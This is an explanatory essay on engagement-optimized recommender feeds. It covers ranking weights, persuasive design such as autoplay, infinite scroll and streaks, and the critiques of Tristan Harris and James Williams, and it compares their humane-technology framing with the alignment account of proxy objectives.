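# The humane-technology critique of engagement optimization, compared with the alignment account

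## What engagement optimization is and who came to object to it

Engagement optimization is the practice of choosing what to show people, and how to show it, to increase engagement, meaning user activity that a company can count, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Social media services, video sites and many news apps do some version of this. Most of the argument has been about the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos that a user sees on opening Facebook, TikTok, YouTube or X (formerly Twitter).

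The feed is produced by a recommender system, which is software that selects and orders items for each user from a larger pool. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces these systems to the 1990s, before social media, when engineers began to filter items by patterns across users, on the principle that people who liked this also liked that. Unlike a search engine, a recommender system usually needs no query. That is much of its usefulness, since nobody can search for news they have not heard about yet. The recommender system is only one part of a social network. The look of a post, the buttons beneath it and other people's posting and sharing also affect users, and most studies cannot separate those effects from the effects of the ranking.

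### From a pool of posts to a feed

Commercial recommender systems differ in detail, but Stray and colleagues, a group that includes engineers from Meta, Google and Spotify, describe a simplified design that many of them share:

1. Moderators and moderation software remove items that break the platform's rules.
2. A fast, rough filter cuts the remaining pool, which can run to billions of items, down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit this user.
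3. A slower model gives each candidate a score, mostly by predicting how the user will react to it, and the system sorts the candidates by score.
4. A last pass compares the top items with one another and spreads out those that are too alike, so that one topic or one author does not fill the screen.

The social network X (2026) has published the code that selects posts for its users' feeds. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the rest of the network for posts similar to those the user has responded to before. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a 2026 walkthrough of the code, a typical request gathers a few thousand candidates. Scoring narrows these to 50, and 35 reach the feed. The system keeps the extra 15 because a safety check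 after the ranking may remove some posts.

The third step is where engagement comes in. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares as input and estimates how likely that user is to take each of a list of actions on each post. X lists fifteen. Eleven are welcome from the company's point of view, among them liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video, lingering over the post and following its author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. A simple formula then turns the predictions into one number:

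**score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))**

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this user takes action *i* on seeing this post, and weightᵢ is how much the company counts that action. The sum runs over all the actions. A machine learning model estimates the probabilities, and people at the company choose the weights.

An invented example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose a feed ranks posts only by likes and comments, a like has a weight of 1, and two posts could take the top place. One is a friend's photograph of a new baby, which the user will probably like but has little to say about. The other is a stranger's complaint about cyclists, which the user is less likely to like but more likely to argue with.

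| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score if a comment has weight 2 | Score if a comment has weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.02 = **0.22** | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Complaint about cyclists | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13 | 0.05 + 0.40 = **0.45** |

The photograph ranks first with a comment weight of 2, and the complaint ranks first with a weight of 10. The order flips at exactly 5, where both posts score 0.25. The user's tastes, the posts and the predictions stay the same. Someone changed only the comment weight, much as Facebook did in 2018 when it raised the weight on comments and other exchanges between people.

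### What real weights look like

Companies rarely publish their weights. X did so on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026) examined them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and copying the link to a post 20. The negative weights were much larger in magnitude: −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

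Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a given viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. Many people misread this, divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. Reports are more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a large weight the chance of a report would barely affect the score. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.004% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.009.

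So a weight reflects both how much a company values an action and a correction for how often the action happens. In *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, each predicted second of viewing has a weight of only 0.004, but a viewer can watch for many seconds and like an item only once. A predicted 125 seconds of viewing contributes as much as a like that is certain to happen.

The same release contains a real instance of the two-post example. When the viewer and the author of an original post follow each other, X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. This lifts the friends' posts that the model predicts the viewer will reply to, while a friend's post that the viewer is unlikely to answer gains almost nothing.

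The weights also change. Under the formula that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author then answered counted for 75, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. By August 2026 a reply was worth five reposts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* warned in its analysis of the 2023 formula that platforms adjust these numbers frequently. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code, Mick found that by December 2026 the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies, which suggests that authors had learned what the formula rewarded. A note from X said that predicted replies do not count towards such a post's rank, but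 Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force.

All this comes from one company, and commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* pointed out that nobody outside X can check whether the published code is the code X runs. The account is probably right in outline, since it matches what practitioners elsewhere describe. The exact numbers are less reliable and would go out of date anyway.

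### Why companies count engagement

Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour, in the normal course of using a platform, that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. A click can therefore count as engagement without being valuable in itself. Platforms rely on engagement because behavioural data are many orders of magnitude more plentiful than survey answers. Companies can ask users directly in a survey whether a post was worth their time, but only a tiny fraction of users ever see one, whereas everyone who scrolls leaves a record of what they did.

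The correlation is loose, though. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, note that a user might reply to a post out of anger, click on something only to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Each of these raises engagement without showing that the user was glad to have seen the item. Optimizing hard for such a measure can widen the gap between it and what it was meant to measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

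Milli and colleagues also tried an alternative on Twitter, with data from millions of users. They treated a post's value to its reader as hidden, and the reader's behaviour as evidence of it. They took a click on "See less often", which seemed hard to misread, to mean that the user did not value the post. From that signal, their model learned how much evidence each other behaviour provided. A retweet turned out to be stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply stronger than a click.

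That ordering fits poorly with X's 2026 weights, which count one reply as much as five reposts. The comparison is imperfect because X's weights also correct for rarity, and because Milli and colleagues had to assume what "See less often" means. Still, a company that wants conversation could reasonably choose different weights from one that wants to show people what they value, and only the company setting the weights sees the alternatives.

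Most recommender systems rely mainly on some form of engagement, but they also use other signals. X lowers a post's score when it predicts that a user will block or report. Many systems add scores for the credibility of a source or the variety of a playlist, and both Facebook and YouTube have surveyed users about what they saw.

### Attention as a scarce good

The usual explanation for why engagement is central is economic, and it starts from an observation older than the web. In a 1971 essay on how organizations should handle information, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the passage. After his neighbours' pair of rabbits multiplied, Simon remarked that a world rich in rabbits is a world poor in lettuce. Information likewise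 uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so somebody has to decide how to allocate that attention.

Simon added that recipients bear most of the cost of information. The price of a newspaper is small compared with the value of the hours spent reading it.

This led to the idea of an attention economy, a market in which companies compete for people's limited attention, usually to sell it to advertisers. *Attention economy*, an introduction by the bank UBS, traces the concept to Simon's 1971 talk. But Simon was writing about managers' information systems, and his advice conflicts with the aim of a modern feed. He argued that a good system absorbs more information than it puts out, so that the manager spends less time receiving it. A recommender system also absorbs far more than it puts out, since it discards nearly everything it could show. When its target is engagement, though,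 a user who spends less time on the service normally counts as a loss.

Advertising explains why companies optimize for engagement. A service that is free to use earns money by placing ads among the posts, as X does after ranking them. With one ad for every five posts, a user who scrolls past 100 posts instead of 50 sees 20 ads instead of 10. If advertisers pay the same for each ad, revenue from that user doubles, while the extra posts cost the company very little because other users wrote them for free. A longer visit also gives the company more data on the user's behaviour, which helps it predict what will hold that user's attention next time. The user gives up the extra time, which the company's accounts do not record.

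Engagement and revenue are less closely linked than this arithmetic suggests. Stray and colleagues caution that optimizing content does not translate directly into revenue in many settings. Even on services funded by advertising, separate recommender systems with different objectives often choose the posts and the ads. Subscription services need customers to renew, which is different from needing them to spend more time on the service, and free services lose money when irritated users leave. A company might therefore have good commercial reasons to give up some engagement today to keep more of its users next year. However, current recommender systems handle such long-term outcomes poorly, while short-term measures such as time spent in an evening are easy to collect.

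### Four positions on the same feeds

People who look at this arrangement disagree about what is wrong with it, and some think that not much is.

- The humane-technology critique, which the Time Well Spent movement began to make in 2013 and the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit organization, took further, holds that products competing for attention exploit human weaknesses.
- Researchers in alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what the people it serves want or value, describe the feed as an optimizer with the wrong objective, a vocabulary that had spread by 2026 to the title of a journal paper on the "value misalignment" of X's feed, which 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) covered.
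- Defenders of consumer choice reply that what people do is good evidence of what they want, so a feed that predicts their behaviour well is mostly giving them what they came for.
- Critics of corporate power think the formula matters less than the fact that a few companies own the feeds, hold the data and set the weights for everyone.

These positions lead to different remedies, so it matters a good deal which one describes the problem best. Someone persuaded by the humane-technology critique might redesign the product, someone persuaded by the alignment account would change what the system optimizes, and a critic of corporate power could regard both as minor changes that leave the same firms in charge. The humane-technology critique and the alignment account concern the same software and many of the same harms, yet legislators took up the humane-technology critique years earlier, and the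 reason is not obvious.

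## How persuasive design holds attention

Much of the humane-technology critique concerns the interface around the ranked posts: the alerts that bring people to an app, and the gestures, counters and timers that keep them there. These are examples of persuasive design, which is interface design intended to change what users do or believe. Its best-known critic, Tristan Harris, worked at Google as a design ethicist and later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2019, which appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), Harris recalled learning about clicker training for dogs, habit formation and social influence at Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab. He said that he and his project partner, one of the future founders of Instagram, built a prototype of Send the Sunshine, an app to relieve depression.

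### Fogg's model

B. J. Fogg, the behaviour scientist who ran the lab, set out its central theory in *A behavior model for persuasive design* (2009). Fogg argued that a person does something only when they have enough motivation, the ability to do it, and a trigger, all at the same moment. Fogg now calls the trigger a prompt, and the website *Fogg Behavior Model* shortens the theory to **B = MAP**, which lists the conditions for behaviour (motivation, ability and a prompt) and is not meant to be calculated.

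A driver who hears the phone buzz may want to read a friend's message but cannot, so ability is missing. Someone at home with the phone on silent could easily read the message but does not know it is there, so the prompt is missing. A designer who wants more people to read their messages can work on whichever element is missing. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *The Fogg Behavior Model*, the main practical lesson is that making an action easier almost always works better than trying to make people want it more. Several of the techniques that critics object to apply this lesson by making it easier to keep using a product.

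The model is much more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence. Fogg holds that when a behaviour does not occur, at least one of the three elements was missing. Unless researchers measure motivation and ability separately, this claim fits any outcome, so the model cannot show that a particular feature works.

Fogg also had misgivings about the field. He says on his website that he warned the US Federal Trade Commission in 2006 about the dangers of future technologies, and that from 2009 his research moved away from persuasive technology towards human behaviour in general, especially health habits. His lab is now called the Behavior Design Lab.

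### One notification through the Hooked loop

Fogg's model explains a single act. Nir Eyal, a writer who had worked in video games and advertising and who later defended the industry against its critics, wanted to explain how an act becomes a habit. His interest was commercial. In *The Hooked Model*, Eyal argues that a company whose users return out of habit does not have to keep paying for marketing to bring them back. He describes a loop with four phases, which an invented notification can illustrate:

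1. **Trigger.** Maya's phone lights up with the words "Daniel commented on your photo". Eyal calls this an external trigger, because it comes from outside the user's own head.
2. **Action.** Maya taps the notification. Here Eyal relies on motivation and ability, as Fogg does. Maya is curious about the comment, and reading it takes one tap.
3. **Variable reward.** The comment might be a compliment, a joke or a single thumbs-up, and Maya cannot tell until she looks. Below it are new posts from other people, a few of them good and most of them dull.
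4. **Investment.** Maya writes a reply and follows one of Daniel's friends. The reply may draw an answer, which would produce another notification, and the new account gives her feed more to show next time.

Eyal expects the external trigger to become unnecessary after enough rounds. When Maya feels bored in a queue, she opens the app without thinking, so boredom has become an internal trigger.

The app's designers left the text of Daniel's comment out of the notification. This makes the notification less useful as a message but more effective as a trigger, because Maya has more reason to open the app.

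### Pull-to-refresh and the slot machine

The third phase is the most important to the theory. In *Variable Rewards*, Eyal traces it to experiments that the psychologist B. F. Skinner described in the 1950s. Animals pressed a lever and received a small treat, a large treat or nothing. They seemed to press it compulsively, unlike animals that got the same treat every time. Eyal thinks people respond similarly to three sorts of uncertain reward: approval from others, finds such as bargains or news, and the satisfaction of mastering or completing something.

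Pull-to-refresh is the critics' favourite example. The user drags the feed down and lets go, and the app checks for new posts. Sometimes something interesting appears and sometimes nothing does. Harris told the senators that the gesture works like a slot machine and has the same addictive qualities.

Anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's study of machine gambling in Las Vegas, *Addiction by Design* (2012), adds substance to the comparison between phones and gambling machines. The gamblers wanted to keep playing more than they wanted to win, and they described an absorbed state they called the machine zone. If phones work the same way, their attraction comes from an unbroken rhythm as well as from surprise, and a feature that removes pauses could hold people even when the rewards are poor.

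A gambler, though, stakes money on every play, and the maker of the machine sets the odds, whereas refreshing a feed takes only time, and much of the uncertainty comes from friends who post at irregular hours. Eyal's examples include email, which is unpredictable because other people decide when to write. So unpredictable rewards are not in themselves a sign of manipulation, although a designer can add to the uncertainty, as with the missing text of Daniel's comment. Neither Harris's testimony nor Eyal's essays offer an experiment in which an app made its rewards more predictable and people then used it less. Without one, applying Skinner's lever findings to the feed rests on analogy, though a plausible one.

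### Removing the places to stop

A stopping cue, such as the end of a chapter or the closing credits of a film, signals that now might be a good time to do something else. Infinite scroll removes one such cue, the bottom of the page, by loading more posts whenever the user nears it. Harris compared it to a glass that somebody keeps refilling, so the drinker never knows when to stop.

Autoplay does something similar for video. When a Netflix programme reaches its credits, the next one starts after five seconds unless the viewer acts to stop it. In Fogg's terms, autoplay reduces the effort needed to continue to zero.

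Both claims can be tested by putting the stopping cue back and seeing whether people stop sooner. Researchers at the University of Chicago did this for autoplay in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024). They recruited 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and randomly assigned half to turn autoplay off and half to leave it on. A browser extension checked that everyone kept to the assigned setting for the 10 to 17 days of the study. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix, which gave the researchers logs for the study period and the six months before it.

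| Measure | Average before the study | Estimated effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a viewing session | 55.9 minutes | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Viewing per day | about 50 minutes | 21 minutes less |
| Gap between programmes within a session | about 1 minute | 24 seconds longer |
| Time between sessions | about 18 hours | no clear change |

The clearest result is for session length, which stayed about the same in the group with autoplay and fell by nearly a third in the group without it. Daily viewing rose in both groups during the study, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix more often, but it rose less among those who had turned autoplay off. The 21 minutes is the difference between these two increases, not a cut from people's earlier viewing. Autoplay lengthened each session, but the last row shows no sign that it affected how soon people came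 back.

Another problem is that the logs record what Netflix played, whether or not anyone was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, and autoplay can start a new episode for a viewer who is already asleep. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from episodes nobody watched. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate watched from unwatched playback, but argue that they measured both groups in the same way. That does not fully answer the concern, because new episodes can start for sleeping viewers only when autoplay is on.

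Still, the mechanism looks much as the critics describe it. One participant said that having to start each episode by hand made it easier to notice they were already on their third. But participants disagreed about whether this was an improvement. Before the study, 95% of them felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience or out of habit, while about a third planned to leave it off. The experiment is good evidence that autoplay changes how long people watch, but weaker evidence that they regret it.

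### The bottomless soup bowl

The evidence on infinite scroll is less direct. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* lists it among the features whose influence researchers still needed to measure. Harris's refilling glass does closely resemble a famous soup experiment, but that experiment has a troubled history.

In *Bottomless bowls* (2005), Brian Wansink, a specialist in consumer behaviour, and two co-authors reported giving soup to 54 people, some in ordinary bowls and others in bowls that slowly refilled through a hidden mechanism. Those with the refilling bowls ate 73% more, an average of 14.7 ounces against 8.5, but they neither believed they had eaten more nor felt fuller.

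Yeager reported in *JAMA Journals Retract Six Papers by Cornell Researcher* that journals had retracted 13 of Wansink's papers by September 2018. That month his employer, Cornell University, announced that an internal investigation had found academic misconduct, including misreported data, according to Ars Technica's *Big nutrition research scandal sees 6 more retractions purging popular diet tips*.

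The soup paper's entry in PubMed, a database of medical research, shows no retraction, but critics found inconsistent numbers in the paper. In *did that bottomless soup bowl experiment ever happen* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked whether Wansink had run the experiment at all, and could not decide. Gelman thought it odd that anyone would go to so much trouble over the apparatus and then be so careless with the results. But the paper had three authors and described the equipment in detail, and a fabrication might have required all three to lie.

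The effect has held up better than the original paper. FORRT's *Bottomless Bowls*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Lopez and colleagues repeated the experiment in a preregistered 2024 study. People with refilling bowls ate 32% more than people with ordinary ones. This is less than half the effect Wansink reported, but it is large enough to matter and is the better figure to cite.

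It is unclear how far the soup findings apply to feeds, because the diners did not know that their bowls were refilling, while someone scrolling can see each new post arrive and has to move a thumb to reach it. The replication makes it more believable that people rely on visible endpoints to decide when they have had enough, but it doesn't measure how much less time they would spend on a feed with a "next page" button.

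*Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the feed. In a laboratory with cushions and blankets, 84 people watched YouTube's short videos on a phone for as long as they liked, up to 30 minutes. The researchers compared four conditions to test cues that drew viewers' attention to themselves, and they report that a live view of the viewer's own face interrupts mindless scrolling. This supports the idea that an interruption can break the rhythm of scrolling. But seeing one's own face is probably more jarring than reaching the end of a page, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of infinite scroll.

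### Counting approval and counting days

Likes and follower counts hold users' attention by showing them attention from other people. Harris argued to the Senate that companies found it cheaper to get users addicted to attention from one another than to keep capturing their attention directly. Someone who posts a photograph has a reason to return and check the response, and each like is something new for the app to notify them about. The count also turns approval into a number people can compare with their friends'. Likes are a variable reward in Eyal's scheme because nobody knows how many a post will get.

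Streaks keep users coming back by penalizing missed days. A streak counts the consecutive days on which a user has done something, such as finishing a lesson on the language app Duolingo or exchanging pictures with a friend on Snapchat, and it normally returns to zero after a missed day. The penalty grows with the streak, so a user on day 200 has much more to lose than one on day 3. On Snapchat the friend loses the streak too, so the user also has an obligation to the friend.

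A streak resembles the investment phase of Eyal's loop. In Eyal's own example, saving pictures on Pinterest helps the site infer what a user likes and show better pictures next time. A longer streak, however, does not improve the lessons. It may still help a learner who wants to practise every day, so some people can see it as encouragement while others see a trap.

The arguments about likes and streaks draw on the familiar ideas that people want approval and dislike losing what they have built up. These ideas are reasonable but do not show how much time either feature adds. Of the techniques discussed here, autoplay has the strongest experimental support. Infinite scroll has indirect support from the soup replication, and the case for pull-to-refresh rests mainly on the comparison with gambling.

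### No learning algorithm required

All of these features can run on very simple software. Autoplay needs a queue and a timer, infinite scroll needs an instruction to fetch more posts near the bottom of the page, and likes and streaks need a counter. A strictly chronological feed, which doesn't predict what anyone will enjoy, could use all of them. Netflix has an elaborate recommender system, but its autoplay often only has to play the next episode, since series made up 86% of the viewing time in the Chicago study.

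The features and the ranking work together. Isola, in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, a 2026 analysis of European regulation, argues that addictive design is best understood as a configuration of the whole service. Infinite scroll keeps supplying posts, while the recommender system chooses ones the user is likely to find rewarding. On that view, testing one feature at a time could understate their combined effect, although it remains the only way to find out which features matter.

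## The humane-technology case against engagement

Tristan Harris first made the case against these techniques to his colleagues at Google. His 2013 slide deck, *A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention*, which Marsden reproduced in *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*, lists five weaknesses that products exploit. People misjudge how long things will take, chase unpredictable rewards, fear missing something, act without thinking when acting is easy, and decide badly under stress. Harris argued that a handful of designers at Google, Apple and Facebook had more influence over people's attention than any such group before, and that users trusted them much as patients trust doctors.

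The deck's first example is a Facebook notification about a photo of the user. Harris thought that a user who clicked "See photo" was really deciding whether to spend the next 20 minutes on Facebook, and he suggested that designers help people forecast this. In an early TED talk, *How better tech could protect us from distraction*, he said that he knew the same notification would lose him 20 minutes and he clicked anyway. A better forecast would help a user who doesn't expect to lose the time, but not one who expects it and clicks anyway, who needs help with self-control. Harris's argument draws on both problems and doesn't always separate them.

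### From a slide deck to a Netflix film

In a Stanford talk, *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (2017), Harris recalled that he had expected Google to fire him over the deck. He sent it to about ten people. The next morning 150 people had it open at once, and later that day 450 did. Colleagues brought it up with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, in three meetings. An executive then gave Harris a place to study ethical design, where he spent the next three years.

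The deck launched a movement called Time Well Spent, named in response to the industry's habit of measuring time spent. James Williams, a Google strategist who later became a philosopher at Oxford, co-founded it in 2014, according to the magazine Nautilus. In 2018 Harris founded the Center for Humane Technology with Aza Raskin, the inventor of infinite scroll, and Randima Fernando, according to the center's *Impact and Story*.

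That February the new Center joined the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media to launch a campaign called Truth About Tech. The announcement, *Common Sense Partners with the Center for Humane Technology* (2018), described plans to teach parents about "digital addiction", draw up ethical standards for designers and press for regulation. In April 2019 Harris presented a broader agenda to about 300 people at a San Francisco jazz hall. He used the term "human downgrading" for the combined damage that technology does to attention, relationships, mental health and democracy.

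The movement reached its largest audience with *The Social Dilemma*, a film Netflix released in September 2020. It combines interviews of Harris and other former technology workers with a drama about a fictional family. Thirty-eight million households watched it within 28 days, and it won two Emmy Awards.

As Harris's audience widened from designers to parents and legislators, his opinion of Google changed. In his 2013 deck, he described Google's incentives as fortunate, because a search company makes money by helping people find something and get on with their lives. In June 2019 he told senators that he had failed to change Google from the inside because companies lacked the right incentive. The problem was already visible in the deck, where his example of staying up until 3 a.m. and regretting it involved YouTube, a Google service.

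### Harris's argument to the Senate

Harris gave the fullest version of the argument in his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2019. He argues that attention is scarce and that companies compete for it in what he calls a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", each appealing to more basic impulses than the last. In his account, they competed first with pull-to-refresh, infinite scroll and likes, then with photo filters that changed how people saw their own faces, and finally with algorithms that predict what will hold each person's attention longest.

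A company might join this race reluctantly. In a hypothetical case, two video apps compete for the same person's time in the evening, and each has to decide whether to add autoplay.

| | Minutes on app A | Minutes on app B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has autoplay | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Only A has autoplay | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Both have autoplay | 35 | 35 | 70 |

Either app gains 15 minutes by adding autoplay, whether or not its rival already has it. If only one app holds back, it loses users' time to the other. Harris made the same point to a reporter in Axios' *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"*, saying that the first company to change "will just get killed" by less ethical competitors. This is the best part of his case because it explains how well-meaning designers can end up making something harmful.

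If total attention were fixed, the last row of the example would also add up to 60, and the race would only move people from one app to another. Users lose time only if the total grows at the expense of sleep, work or friends. Harris thinks it does grow, and told the senators that companies "frack" for attention by getting people to do three or four things at once. But in that case both companies end up with more attention than they started with, and neither has much reason to agree to stop. The 2013 deck called the situation a tragedy of the commons, in which people who overuse a shared resource all end up worse off. In the example only the user ends up worse off, which makes a voluntary agreement between the companies unlikely and strengthens the case for outside rules.

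Harris compared YouTube's model of each viewer, which the viewer never sees, to a voodoo doll. Every click and like makes the doll resemble the viewer more closely, and YouTube tests millions of videos on it to find the ones that will keep the viewer watching. Harris said that platforms could already predict whether someone was lonely, had low self-esteem or was about to start a relationship. He likened using YouTube to playing chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion.

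Apart from the voodoo image, this is a fair description of how a recommender system scores posts. The chess comparison is less fair because one chess player's win is the other's loss, whereas a viewer can be glad to have seen a video that YouTube also profited from. Harris quoted a YouTube executive's statement that recommendations drive 70% of the site's traffic. This shows that people often accept the suggestions, but not that they would have been better off refusing them. Harris then said that algorithms had already taken control of two billion people's thoughts, which is far more than his evidence supports.

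Companies say they give people what they want, and they treat users as equal parties to a contract. Harris replied that agreement means little when one side knows so much more than the other, an argument that doesn't require companies to control users' minds. As a childhood magician, he learned that a volunteer who picks a card feels free even when the magician has influenced the choice. Someone who taps on the next video may be in a similar position, choosing from a menu that a company arranged with information the user cannot see.

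Harris objects to persuasive techniques when the designer understands them better than the user does and has a conflicting goal. Unequal knowledge alone does not make consent worthless, since few readers feel exploited by a librarian who knows far more about books than they do. When an audience member at Stanford asked Harris how to judge a persuasive technique, he used Snapchat's streak counter as an example. He said that the engineers understand the technique and the teenagers do not, and that the two sides also have different goals, because the company wants daily use. He then imagined the same counter in a meditation app, where it seems harmless because the user wants to meditate every day.

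Under fiduciary law, professionals such as lawyers and trustees must put their clients' interests first, because clients depend on expertise they cannot easily check. Harris thought that platforms belonged in the same category as lawyers, therapists and priests, but were in an even more dangerous position. He asked the Senate Commerce Committee to picture a priest who hears two billion people's confessions, uses a supercomputer to find patterns in them, and sells access to the confession booth. A priest who earned money this way could hardly put the person confessing first, so Harris concluded that the platforms' business model had to change.

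The comparison makes a good case for some duty, but it doesn't specify what that duty would require. A lawyer can ask a client what outcome they want, and doctors broadly agree on what counts as health. But a feed serves billions of people, most of whom have never said what they want from it. Harris didn't explain who would decide what was in their interests, or how a court could tell when a platform had acted against those interests.

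### Williams and the faulty GPS

Williams (2018), in *Stand Out of Our Light*, gave users' own goals a much larger role. While working at Google, he noticed that he had more technology in his life than ever and found it harder than ever to do what he wanted. He observed that people have goals like learning the piano or spending more time with their families, while the goals on the dashboards around him were views, time on site and clicks.

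Williams compares this to a faulty GPS that first takes the driver a few streets from the right address, then miles away on the next trip, and eventually to another city when the driver wants to go home. Anyone would return such a device, yet people put up with phones that misdirect their time in a similar way. He calls engagement targets "petty, subhuman goals", since nobody wakes up hoping to spend as long as possible on social media.

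Engagement can still track what people want even if nobody has it as a goal. Readers don't aim to turn as many pages as possible, for example, but the number of pages they read might still be a decent guide to whether they are enjoying a novel. Williams's argument therefore works only if engagement diverges from what people want.

Time Well Spent worked with Moment, an app that tracks how long people spend in other apps, to ask 200,000 people to rate the apps they used most. Nautilus reported that, on average, people were less happy with an app the more time they spent in it. But people who install a time tracker are probably already worried about their phone use, and respondents saw their screen time before they rated the apps, which could have caused some of their unhappiness.

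Williams says his argument does not require addiction. He thought the word would backfire, because a company could reply that its product isn't clinically addictive and then treat the moral question as settled. He also found comparisons between phones and drugs moralizing. This sets him apart from the Truth About Tech campaign. The main evidence of addiction that Common Sense Media offered was a 2016 survey in which half of teenagers said they felt addicted to their devices, and a teenager can feel addicted without meeting any clinical definition. A critic who follows Williams can accept that objection and still ask whether the teenager wanted to spend the evening that way. Williams isn't entirely consistent, since he also likens feeds to slot machines, but his conclusion doesn't depend on that comparison.

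Williams describes three levels of damage. A notification can pull someone away from a task. Over months or years, many such diversions can keep people from living the lives they want. At the deepest level, people may lose some of their ability to reflect and control themselves, which makes it harder to "want what we want to want", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Most people have experienced the first level. The third would be the most serious and is by far the hardest to demonstrate.

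Williams argued against waiting for proof, because the technology changes too fast and its users differ too much for science ever to establish the effects of digital media as it has for drugs. Demanding randomized trials first, he wrote, is like asking for proof that an approaching army has bullets in its guns. The comparison works only if the army is hostile, which is the point in dispute. Trials are also more feasible than he suggested, as the Chicago autoplay experiment showed. He could reply more strongly that a product ought to be on its user's side to begin with, so the burden of proof belongs to the company.

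Williams's main remedy was to make advertising support people's intentions, meaning the goals they endorse on reflection, instead of capturing their attention. Like Harris, he did not blame individual designers, and he expected little from asking companies to restrain themselves.

### What the critics meant by "align"

These critics repeatedly described the problem in terms of alignment. In the prize essay that led to his book, *Extracts from Stand Out of Our Light*, Williams wrote that technologies direct people towards goals that "may or may not align with our own". The book describes a "deep misalignment" between people's goals and those of their technologies, and proposes aligning them. By February 2018 the Center for Humane Technology was describing its purpose as "realigning technology with humanity's best interests".

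Harris also knew the literature on dangerous AI, at least in outline. At Stanford in November 2017 he described the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole world into them. He said people working on AI safety worried about building such a machine in the future, but "this basically already happened", because companies had given an AI the goal of capturing attention and called it a news feed. The only solution, he argued, was to put the AI "on the same side of the table as us". Stanford's summary of a clip from the talk, *A More Ergonomic Relationship with Tech* (2017), describes its subject as "better aligning today's systems with human values", although that wording is the university's.

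Harris also understood proxy objectives, which are measurable targets that stand in for what someone really cares about. Before joining Google, he ran a startup called Apture, whose software let people reading an article look up more about its subject. He recruited his staff by telling them they would help people learn. But his customers were publishers such as *The Economist*, who wanted readers to stay on their sites longer, so Apture had to deliver that. Harris thought Facebook had similarly replaced its mission of making the world "more open and connected" with a target of engaging people.

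However, Harris usually used "misalignment" to mean a conflict of interest between a company and its users. A feed that maximizes advertising revenue may be doing exactly what its owner wants. The question is then who the system's principal is, meaning the person or group on whose behalf it should act, and improving the software cannot settle that. Under the fiduciary argument, the principal should be the user.

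The movement was much weaker on what should replace engagement inside the software. A ranking system needs an objective function, a formula that gives each possible outcome a score for the system to make as high as it can. The critics' best candidate came from Couchsurfing, a website that matched travellers with people who had a free couch. In his TED talk, Harris explained that from 2007 the company estimated how many hours a guest and host had spent together, asked both of them how good the experience was, and subtracted the time they had spent on the website. The company called the result "net orchestrated conviviality":

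**net orchestrated conviviality = positive hours together − hours on the website**

If two people spent 3 hours on the site and then enjoyed 20 hours together, the visit would score 17. An engagement metric would count the 3 hours as a success. Harris imagined a dating service that counted fulfilling relationships instead of swipes, and a cooking network that counted the articles people were glad to have read and subtracted the ones they weren't.

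So the movement did propose something measurable, and it counted screen time against the service. But the formula suits a service whose benefits come after the user leaves the website, and much of what people want from a feed, such as news, jokes or a friend's photographs, is on the screen. Couchsurfing could also ask about a visit once it was over, while a feed has to score thousands of posts before the user has seen any of them. Goodhart's law would apply here too, since a company that optimized hard for reported good times would have an incentive to coax better ratings from users.

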